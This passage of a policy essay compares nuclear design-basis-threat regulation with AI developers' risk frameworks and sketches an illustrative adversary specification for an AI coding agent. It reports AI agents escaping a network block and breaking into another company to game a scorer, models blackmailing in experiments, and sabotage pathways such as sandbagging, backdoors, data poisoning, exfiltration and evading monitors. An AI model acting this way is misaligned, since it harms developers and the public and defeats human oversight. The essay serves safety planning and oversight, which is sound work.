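Recording such reasons is good practice by the IAEA's standard, because it shows when to reconsider. The first reason would no longer hold once a single stolen copy could do catastrophic harm. The second means the problem has to be handled elsewhere, since a misaligned model with employee-like access is itself a sophisticated insider. Under the current policy, the developer should make "a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds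 of a later global catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "substantially" or the required strength of the argument.

### What lawmakers added

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control covers cases where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because of deception or power-seeking.

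Under the Code, developers write scenarios for each risk showing how the harm could come about. They also write a "security goal" naming the attackers their security must stop, which must include non-state outside groups, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. Unusually, the Code's provisions on insiders also cover models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage.

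The Code thus specifies what developers must define but lets them decide how severe a scenario to assume, whether their security goal includes state actors, and which tiers of risk are acceptable, although they must justify the tiers and add a safety margin. Two signatories could both comply while planning for very different adversaries.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is more exact about outcomes. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

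- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments and the attack on Hugging Face fall outside the second item only because neither came near the damage threshold. The phrase "a single incident" also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents, such as a flaw that costs 100,000 companies $20,000 each over a year, or $2 billion in all. The definition determines only what large developers must discuss in their published frameworks. SB 53 sets no acceptance criterion, so a developer that accurately describes a high risk may still comply.

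The laws have nevertheless widened what developers discuss in public. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). It has entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older framework.

### Anthropic's first attempt at a misalignment case

None of these standards shows what a convincing argument about a misaligned model would look like. Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument in October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the models then in use might commit sabotage, meaning actions of their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible".

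Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, writes that the team first hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Like an aircraft's separate channels, independent arguments would seldom all fail at once.

None of the three arguments was strong enough in practice. The argument from inability was already dubious in 2025, because models could do "quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The argument from intentions almost worked. Bowman is fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign aims, but the team could not rule out that something unusual in one conversation would make a model act out of character and give it a chance to do damage. The argument from control failed because neither Anthropic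 nor its rivals had all the necessary monitoring infrastructure.

The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, each defined by the first critical action a model would have to take, such as tampering with the results of a safety experiment. It then defended a few dozen smaller claims and used them to argue, pathway by pathway, that the risk was low. The list resembles a reactor's list of postulated accidents and brought similar benefits. For example, the team found that two or three pathways depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking.

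Anthropic (2025) describes the evidence as strongly reassuring about pathways in which a model would have to work reliably for a long time without detection, and less reassuring about others. The report took six months and involved conversations with hundreds of people. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report did not cover.

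Bowman prefers the name "risk report" because "safety case" suggests a rigour that other fields base on decades of failure statistics and that AI developers do not have.

### How the estimate moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has since published such reports routinely. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), issued in April for Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its overall estimate to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

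The August report uses eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

- holding back effort across safety research, or undermining particular projects
- planting backdoors in code for later models to use, or poisoning those models' training data
- escaping to outside computers, or running unnoticed inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

For these pathways, Anthropic calculates risk in the same general way as the threat formula Cox criticised. It multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then adds the results for three kinds of misalignment. Two of these are "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up across many situations, including tests, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in conditions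 rare enough for testers to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated low together with harm | Rated low together with probability | Low |

Many of the entries depend on one claim, that current models are unlikely to be able to plan and act covertly. If it is true, the absence of bad behaviour in the records is good evidence that there is little to find, but if it is false, several entries are wrong at once. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of pervasive misalignment and safeguards would miss 30% of the harm. If covert ability raised those figures to 1 in 100 and 90%, their product would be 30 times higher. The claim is therefore a possible source of common-cause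 failure in the argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same blogger, thezvi, broadly accepts the "low" rating for present models but not that eight pathways are enough. Showing that eight listed dangers are under control is weak evidence about unlisted ones, particularly if the company designed its safeguards around those eight. The company's report also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work, and it does not treat cyberattacks as a core threat. The July attack on Hugging Face fits none of the eight pathways neatly, because the agents broke into an outside company to find clues about a scorer.

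He also doubts that Anthropic would notice sabotage, since the company missed its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Anthropic's claim about detection covers the work its models do inside the company, so this failure doesn't directly refute the claim. The failure is still a precursor, because a step that the argument relies on failed in a similar setting.

METR has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, and Bowman says the reviewers disagreed on some details but accepted the conclusion. METR later found weaker evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which also had to show that the company's models could not yet automate research. The models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees,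 as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. Those employees were a narrower group than the expert panels behind NUREG-1150. The trust that may demand an outside review had not asked for one of the August report.

### What counts as a hazard?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by safety engineers, makes the more basic criticism that research on safety cases for AI alignment borrows the name from older industries but little of the method. In those industries, engineers begin by identifying hazards (potential sources of harm) and hazardous events (in which harm can occur). They then reduce the risk from each, starting with the design.

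AI researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hazard. Some include only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while Buhl and colleagues define hazards more broadly. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards a badly specified goal is a hazard in every case, only when the damage might reach billions of dollars, or only when the model is also superintelligent and scheming. Nobody has said who decides which definition applies. A developer that picks the last one could leave out smaller failures that might lead to larger ones.

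They also object to safety arguments that consider a model only after training ends. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout its development, and tests are one part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases instead conclude that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. This is an especially poor basis for confidence when the model can recognise tests.

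Their own example shows how hard the definitions they quote are to apply. It lists "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as a hazardous event. Under those definitions it looks more like a hazard, because a model can be deceptive for months without anything happening. Anthropic's pathways fit the definition of an event better, since each starts with an action that somebody could in principle observe. They help less with the objection about timing, because most of the supporting evidence still comes from the behaviour of trained models.

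The standards differ most in how they specify the adversary and what they provide for when their assumptions fail:

| Standard | Adversary specified | Acceptance criterion | Provision for what lies beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Mostly abilities, whoever uses them | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Research categories for dangers not yet measurable |
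| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Small teams, well-resourced groups, states, insiders and the model, depending on ability | A strong argument, with no numerical limit | Stronger adversaries at higher thresholds; regular risk reports |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Thieves by RAND level; a model that evades oversight | A reviewed case that the remaining risk is acceptable | Research on models whose reasoning cannot be monitored |
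| EU *Code of Practice* | Non-state outsiders, insiders (including models) and others the developer expects | Risk tiers that the developer sets, with a safety margin | A search for further risks; serious incidents reported within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | None, only types of incident | None, though developers must publish their own thresholds | Critical incidents reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
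| Anthropic's misalignment risk reports | A misaligned model following one of eight pathways | A rating in words, such as "low" | An argument that unlisted pathways add little risk |

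## What would a design-basis adversary for an AI system specify?

Current standards supply only parts of a design basis, so a developer that wanted the adversary, the limits on harm and the fallback plan in one document would have to write that document itself. The specification below, for a fictional company, uses example numbers to illustrate how the parts fit together. They are not recommendations for real developers.

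The company is an AI developer whose staff use its newest model as a coding agent. In each session, an employee gives the agent one task, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs tests and proposes a change. Staff start 100 million sessions a year, averaging an hour each, so about 11,400 copies of the agent are running at any moment.

Developers often use a model internally before anyone outside the company can. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally before giving it to a small group of customers. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

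### From threat assessment to adversary

The developer can follow the IAEA's five tasks, starting with screening. The developer first lists what an attack could damage: product code, customer data, the model's weights, the training data for the next model, and the monitoring system. Then it lists who might attack. The company's ordinary security plan already covers outside hackers and dishonest employees, and ordinary testing covers honest mistakes by the agent. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task stays on the list because agents have already done so. An agent that pursues a hidden aim for years goes into the plan for events beyond the design basis, since nobody has observed such an aim.

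The IAEA's rule against counting existing defences when defining a threat is hard to apply to an AI agent's permissions, because they both describe the agent and restrain it. If a network block keeps the agent off the internet, planners may be tempted to leave out attacks on other companies, but agents at OpenAI got past such a block in July. The developer specifying the adversary therefore assumes that any one boundary around the agent fails, an approach borrowed from the single-failure criterion for reactors.

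Collating works differently for a model than for people because every copy of a model has all of that model's skills. Planners can therefore combine a model's best result in programming with its best result in computer security without breaking the IAEA's realism rule. Access still varies between copies, because the developer grants it session by session. Planners should combine the access of different copies only if the copies can share it, as they could in the attack on Hugging Face.

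The developer then adjusts for policy by adding margin, which has its own column here so that readers can see how much of each assumption rests on evidence:

| Attribute | Level the evidence supports | Source of evidence | Level assumed after margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and permissions | Edits one project's code and runs tests, but cannot change anyone's access | Permission records, and testers who try to go further | Any one boundary fails, so the agent reaches the internet or another project |
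| Task horizon | Attacks that would take a skilled person 16 hours | Timed tasks, after training the model on similar ones | 64 hours |
| Skills | A good programmer and a competent security specialist | Skill tests with safety filters off | The company's best specialist in every relevant skill |
| Knowledge of safeguards | Published methods, and any monitoring code the agent can open | Searches of training data and shared files | The whole design, except passwords and the random choice of sessions for human review |
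| Persistence across sessions | No memory, but notes in files can keep a plan going for several days | Past incidents, and planted notes that later sessions may follow | 30 days |
| Coordination between copies | Hundreds of copies exchange messages and divide up work | The July attack, and tests with many copies | All 11,400 running copies cooperate |
| Aim | Breaks rules to finish its task | Incidents, tests and training logs | Also sabotages work when this does not help its task |

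Tailoring produces a second version of the table for agents that work on the training code or the monitoring system, because their access lets them do more damage with the same skills. After security staff, researchers and outside reviewers have commented, one named person outside the product team approves the document.

### How good is the evidence for each row?

Permission records are the easiest evidence to collect, but they may not rule out much. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions it considered, so limited permissions alone could not rule out any pathway to harm.

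The developer has to choose the success rate at which to measure the task horizon. An employer needs an agent that completes a task nearly every time, but a saboteur running many copies needs only one of them to succeed. If an attack works one time in ten and ten copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. The 16 hours in the table should therefore be the length of task at which the model succeeds one time in ten, which will be longer than its horizon at 50%. At the current pace of growth, the fourfold margin lasts about eight months.

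Evidence about aims is weaker. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents. These cases are a reason to include sabotage in the margin, but they can't show how often it happens.

A developer can also look for causes of bad aims in the training process. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether any training exercise rewarded seeking power or pursuing goals far beyond the task, and found none that scored highly. In a separate check for exercises that rewarded cheating, it found and fixed numerous problems but missed some. Neither check would find an aim the model had picked up before these exercises, from the large body of text it first learned from. Anthropic believes its models' blackmail in experiments came from that earlier stage.

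The behaviour of previous models offers some reassurance if the new model is similar to them. Anthropic gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier releases had been. The fictional developer could make this a rule and add more margin whenever a new model's scores rise by more than usual.

### Acceptance criteria

The developer next decides which harms the safeguards must prevent. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend breaking the vague claim that AI "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the server. They would have developers check whether each AI system could cause such an outcome alone, and then whether several could cause it together. In the illustration, the safeguards must keep any attack by the adversary in the table within five limits:

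- **Code:** a harmful change reaches at most 1% of customers, and staff can reverse it within an hour.
- **Data:** at most 1,000 customer records leave the systems where they belong.
- **Outsiders:** the agent changes nothing on computers that belong to anyone else.
- **Weights:** no copy of the model leaves the company.
- **Control:** staff can stop every copy within five minutes of deciding to.

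Exceeding any of these limits counts as a severe event. An agent can attempt something forbidden without causing one, just as a pipe in a reactor can break without the reactor exceeding its temperature limit.

The IAEA has operators turn the threat description into attack scenarios to test the safeguards. Each scenario sets out the attacker's likely path, the time needed to get through each barrier and the chance of detection along the way. For an AI agent, these times may determine which kind of safeguard can work. If staff need 20 minutes to respond to an alert, and an attack takes an hour from its first forbidden step to the harm, an alert in the first 40 minutes gives them enough time to respond. If the agent needs only ten minutes, staff cannot respond in time to prevent the harm, so the safeguard has to block the action automatically.

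### Beyond the design basis

The illustration leaves out a hidden aim that survives from one model to the next, abilities above the assumed levels, help from an employee who controls the safeguards, and copies of the model already running on outside computers. The fallback follows the NRC's approach to natural disasters and assumes that the safeguards have failed, whatever the reason.

Staff cut the agent's machines off from the network, cancel every password the agent could have used, and restore code and data from backups that no agent has ever been able to change. They then work without the agent until they understand what happened. The backups must go back much further than the 30 days in the table, because the agent could have started its sabotage long before anyone noticed. The developer cannot switch off other people's computers, so it needs agreements with cloud providers and the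 authorities, made before an emergency, for dealing with copies of the agent outside the company.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safeguard can create hazards of its own. If engineers add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft, they must also consider what happens when that system fails. An emergency stop could likewise interrupt an urgent repair and leave a customer's service half changed. The developer should therefore rehearse the stop on working systems, with the staff who would use it.

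### The failure budget

A failure budget limits how often severe events may happen and divides that limit among the things that have to go wrong. In the illustration, one session in 10 million includes a harmful attempt, and the safeguards fail on one attempt in 1,000:

10⁸ sessions × 10⁻⁷ attempts per session × 10⁻³ failures per attempt = 0.01 severe events per year

That is ten attempts a year and one severe event a century. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment, which is a tenth of the yearly chance of a severe event here. But they mean catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars, and they recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes. The fictional developer would need to set a much lower limit on the chance of any severe event on that scale.

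Testers could support the safeguards' figure with 3,000 independent attacks that all fail, which would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Supporting the figure for the attempt rate would take 30 million sessions without a harmful attempt, or about 110 days of normal use, and would work only if the monitors recognised every attempt. Before deployment, the developer has to rely on estimates of rare behaviour extrapolated from smaller tests. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) makes a similar calculation for human misuse. Testers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer uses the result in a risk model.

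The budget is very sensitive to the attempt rate. If a new model attempted harm in every session, the same safeguards would let through about 11 severe events in the first hour. Stopping every copy within five minutes would reduce that to about one.

The budget also assumes the safeguards fail independently from one attempt to the next. A shared flaw would break that assumption. Suppose the developer changes the model or the safeguards five times a year, and each change has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that makes the safeguards useless against every copy. The chance of such a flaw is then about 5% a year. The 1% is invented, but mistakes of this general kind happen. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider them a significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but said the same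 standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

If the flaw lasts all year, all ten attempts succeed:

| State of the safeguards | Chance in a given year | Severe events in such a year | Contribution to the yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as tested | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| Defeated by a shared flaw | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

The average rises to 0.51 severe events a year, about 50 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Making the safeguards ten times more reliable in ordinary use would barely change the total, but finding and fixing the flaw within a week would cut its contribution to about 0.01, the size of the original budget. The developer should therefore attack its own safeguards every few days, and after every change, instead of relying on one large test before launch. A second safeguard of a different design would also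 help, to the extent that the two fail independently.

### What reopens the specification

The fictional developer reviews the specification after any of these events:

- a new model, or further training of the current one
- new tools, permissions or kinds of work for the agent
- an incident, at this company or another, that exceeds a level in the table
- a change to a safeguard, or a test in which one fails
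- a number of attempts that does not fit the budget
- six months without a review.

Some of these triggers already exist. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a broader review in August 2026, prompted by an unreleased model reaching outside systems during a test. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions, paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and began rewriting its safety rules.

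Both unusually high and unusually low counts should set off the trigger based on the budget. If the average really is ten attempts a year, 20 or more in one year would happen by chance only about once in 300 years, so the developer should conclude that the model is worse than assumed. A year with no recorded attempts would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 years, so either the model is better than assumed or the monitors are missing attempts. Staff could find out which by planting harmless imitation attacks and counting how many the monitors catch.

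A review need not change the specification, but the developer needs a rule for what to do while the review is under way. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke approval immediately if new evidence invalidates it. The fictional developer could be somewhat more flexible. It would hold back any new model or permission until the review was complete. After an incident, it would immediately remove the agent's internet access and end its long sessions, under an alert level agreed in advance.

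### Three objections

Describing the adversary's attributes instead of particular attacks reduces the problem that no list can include what nobody has foreseen. Few planners would have predicted that agents would break into another company to learn how a test was scored. But a planner who assumed rule-breaking, a failed internet block and thousands of cooperating copies would have been prepared for such an attack without guessing its purpose. This is easy to claim in hindsight, because the July attack supplied much of the evidence for those rows.

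The table also leaves out influence over staff, which is on the IAEA's list of attributes. None of its seven rows covers an agent that persuades an employee to approve a harmful change. Adding a row would fix this omission, but people who write a list are poorly placed to find everything missing from it. Clymer and colleagues propose that an outside team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which evaluators would read alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. An outside team will miss things too, so the developer still needs the fallback plan.

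The objection that a capable model will exceed the specification is harder to answer. A margin works only if the developer can measure the ability it is adding to. Axios reports that Anthropic became less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability. A model that completes every 16-hour task in a test might manage 20-hour tasks or 200-hour ones, so the developer can't calculate a margin of four times its ability. A model that deliberately underperforms creates the same problem at any level of ability.

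The specification should set an upper limit on the capabilities it covers. Once the tests can't distinguish a new model from its predecessor, or testers can't rule out deliberate underperformance, the developer can no longer claim that the model falls within the design basis. The developer must then either restrict the agent's access until it has harder tests, which reduces the useful work the agent can do, or show that the model would not attempt serious harm even if it could succeed. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on such arguments as models improve, but they think ruling out a model that is only pretending to be well behaved will probably take fundamental research advances.

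Developers may also meet the specification exactly and neglect everything else, for example by removing safeguards it doesn't require. If no row in the table requires human review of a certain kind of change, a manager under pressure to cut costs will ask why the company pays for it. The IAEA's rule against counting existing defences exists to prevent this. Before removing any safeguard, including one the specification doesn't mention, the fictional developer could require a written reason and repeat the attack tests with that safeguard disabled.

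AI developers can also train the model to pass the tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs in each of 100 situations, and the specification requires testing in 20 of them. Training on those 20 might eliminate the misbehaviour in them but leave the other 80 unchanged. The measured rate would then fall from 10% to zero, while the true average across all 100 would fall only to 8%. Nuclear engineers cannot do the equivalent, because they have no control over how strong an earthquake is.

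The form of the requirement affects how easily developers can pass by doing the minimum. The IAEA describes a prescriptive approach, in which the regulator lists the measures operators must install without telling them about the threat, and a performance-based approach, in which operators receive the threat description and must show that their own measures work against it. A developer given a prescriptive list can stop once it has installed everything on it. A performance-based requirement is harder to meet with little effort if outside testers write new scenarios for every review and keep them from the people who train the model. Testers could also report results on familiar and unfamiliar scenarios separately, since a large gap would suggest that the developer had prepared for the test. These steps help less if the model recognises the new scenarios as tests.

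## Who draws the boundary, and what pressures move it?

The fictional developer's specification takes effect when one person approves it. That person decides how strong an adversary the company will pay to withstand, and evidence about the adversary cannot fully settle that decision. Nuclear regulators have made similar decisions for decades, and their records show how money and politics affect them.

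### Cost and responsibility

Under the IAEA guide, the threat a site must plan for is partly a policy decision. Governments may weigh a facility's value to society, the harm an attack could do and the cost of protection. They may also consider how well society protects other things that could cause similar harm, such as explosives or dangerous chemicals. If a chemical store with the same potential death toll is lightly guarded, a government might decide not to make a nuclear site plan for an attack by a large armed group. Operators can tell the regulator what each option would cost, so the companies that pay for the protection have some influence over how much is required.

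Cost also affects which attackers are the government's responsibility rather than the operator's. Shifting more of them to the government saves the operator money but doesn't make them less dangerous, so it is safe only if the government has a working plan for those attackers.

If an AI developer excludes a very capable model from its design basis, no other body is obviously placed to defend against that model. Police and intelligence agencies could help against people who steal a model, and a government could order cloud providers to shut down escaped copies. But while the model is on the developer's own computers, the developer will usually understand it and the safeguards better than any agency does. Developers also have a weaker case for passing on the responsibility than nuclear plant owners do, because a developer can decide not to train or run a model, while a plant owner can't stop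 hostile armies from existing. A regulator could therefore require developers to name the body that has agreed to deal with each adversary they exclude, and to restrict the model if no body has agreed.

### Why the American threat leaves out aircraft

When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2007, about 820 of the 919 public comments included requests for protection against aircraft. Many commenters wanted "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables standing some distance from the reactor buildings.

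The NRC replied that active defence against an airliner would take military weapons such as ground-based missiles. A plant would have little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and firing could harm people nearby. The NRC left prevention to the armed forces and the aviation authorities, and required plants to prepare to limit the damage. Studies of a few plants found that a crash was unlikely both to damage the core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

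This explains why guards should not shoot at airliners, but it does not rule out steel barriers, which require no authority to fire weapons. The NRC rejected barriers because it considered the existing measures to limit damage sufficient. So the exclusion depends on those engineering studies as well as on the limits of a private guard force.

Some commenters suspected that the real reason was cost. The NRC agreed that the law bars it from considering cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, citing a 1987 court ruling, and said it had not considered cost. But it added that cost could play a part in the detailed guidance on how plants comply. Some of that guidance is secret, so the public cannot check whether a decision about cost has also lowered protection.

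The NRC also declined to define exactly where a plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins, saying a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It preferred that the two plan a joint response. If attackers were stronger than the force the guards had prepared for, it expected the guards to keep fighting, with less chance of success. Joint planning keeps each side from waiting for the other, but makes it harder to establish afterwards who should have prepared.

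### How the 2003 threat changed in draft

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) traces how the NRC strengthened the threat after September 11. NRC analysts sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties in January 2003, and the commissioners approved the final version that April. The industry, through the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several items:

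| Item in the draft | Industry's objection | Analysts' final advice | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle bomb | Unlikely, and some sites lack the land to keep it far enough away | Reduce it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Certain weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against | Drop several, keep others | Removed two more |
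| Active, violent insider | $2–8 million per site, plus $5 million a year | Keep | Kept, but sites could count staff screening as making one less likely |

The industry's estimates of the cost of defending against an insider total $130–520 million initially and $325 million a year afterward across the 65 sites then operating. The companies that made these estimates would have had to pay that cost.

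GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" and did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result. It criticized having the same analysts judge the intelligence and hear the industry's objections, which created the appearance of influence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and told Congress that the report detailed inappropriate influence. The evidence in GAO's public report better supports the narrower criticism, because the analysts also had their own reasons, such as that attackers had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft.

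The NRC told GAO in a letter that it had deliberately sought comments while the analysis was still under way because plants needed better security quickly after September 11. It said that in future it would separate the two steps from the start.

The commissioners' own changes are harder to justify. They removed two weapons, although the analysts had reported that one had turned up in caches inside the United States and that the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered these weapons typical of an "enemy of the United States", and a 1967 rule written with Cuba in mind exempts plants from defending against such enemies. Another wanted to know first whether a private force could reasonably be expected to defend against the weapons. A third supported including one of them because he thought the defence was affordable.

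The NRC commissioners had no written criteria for what a private force could reasonably defend against, so nobody could show that any of them had misapplied the standard. GAO recommended writing such criteria, partly to reduce the commissioners' discretion, and NRC officials objected to detailed criteria for that reason.

AI developers could easily adopt both of GAO's remedies. The staff who assess a model's abilities would finish and sign their assessment before anyone told them what each safeguard costs. Managers could still lower the assumed threat, but only in a separate document that gave their reasons.

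### The 2026 security proposal

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules in response to a May 2025 presidential order that the agency reduce unnecessary burdens and "be responsive to credible risks". NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in the press release (NRC, 2026) that the rules have too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

The proposal would leave the design basis threat in place for reactors but change what plants must do about it:

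- Plants could choose their own number of armed responders, where the current minimum is ten.
- With the commissioners' prior approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside.
- Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one a year.
- The goal would change from preventing serious damage to the core or sabotage of used fuel to keeping any release of radioactivity below set dose limits.
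- A plant that could show that no attack within the design basis threat would exceed those limits, even without guards or operators stepping in, would be exempt from most of the physical-security rule.

"High assurance" would also become "reasonable assurance". The commissioners had already decided in 2016 that the two meant the same in practice.

The NRC justifies these changes mainly by citing better detection technology, mature training programmes and new reactor designs. It does not argue that attackers have become weaker. In the physical-security part, it therefore uses "credible risks" less as a claim about evidence than as a reason to remove requirements it considers too detailed.

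The NRC estimates net savings over 30 years of $561 million at a 7% annual discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3%. More than 99% of the savings would go to the industry. The estimate covers the whole package, including changes to drug testing, so it does not show how much plants would save on guards.

The Union of Concerned Scientists objected on the day of the announcement. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman says the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". He argues that the new goal would tolerate attacks with worse consequences than Three Mile Island. He also argues that local police have other duties and too little training to replace a plant's own guards. But he welcomes stricter protection for some more highly enriched fuels.

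The dose figures support Lyman's comparison, because the limit of 25 rem at the site boundary is more than 250 times the highest dose anyone there could have received from the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC answers that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, and that the new goal is meant for designs without a conventional core. But existing plants could choose to adopt the new approach.

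The rule is still a proposal. Comments were originally due by 27 July, but NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) appeared ten days before that deadline.

Changes to the NRC's own inspections are further along. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* describes a vote on 3 April 2026 to inspect plant security with about half the previous resources. Frazin (2026) reports in *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* that companies will lead the mock attacks on their own plants from 2028. The written threat can stay the same while a company that would have to pay for any weakness becomes responsible for finding it.

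### Who decides for AI?

AI developers mostly write their own standards, so competition can affect those standards directly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses could therefore depend on how far ahead it is, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

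A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one catches up, the pause may leave the world no safer. But any developer can describe its rivals as careless, and if they all reason this way, nobody pauses. A reactor owner can't use this argument to justify running without emergency cooling, because the same regulator can also shut down its competitors.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers making these decisions at all. Both are from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that these groups keep terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but replace the demanding methods behind them. Their main concern is military AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China has become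 a reason to accept lower standards.

Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and let the public's representatives decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and West say that AI has no such publicly agreed limit, so developers set their own.

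This is a strong objection to a company deciding alone which catastrophes are credible. But Khlaaf and West make the nuclear precedent look more democratic than it was. Four commissioners set the 2003 design-basis threat in secret, after their staff had asked the industry what meeting it would cost. A public authority can be held accountable, but GAO's report shows that somebody still has to check how it uses its power.

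Outside audits are one way to do that checking. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

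An auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework can identify violations but has no grounds to object that the framework is too weak. The NRC's old exercises against three attackers had the same limitation. An audit would be more useful if the auditor also had to report which adversaries the developer had excluded and whether the recorded reasons for excluding them still held.

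### In defence of negotiation

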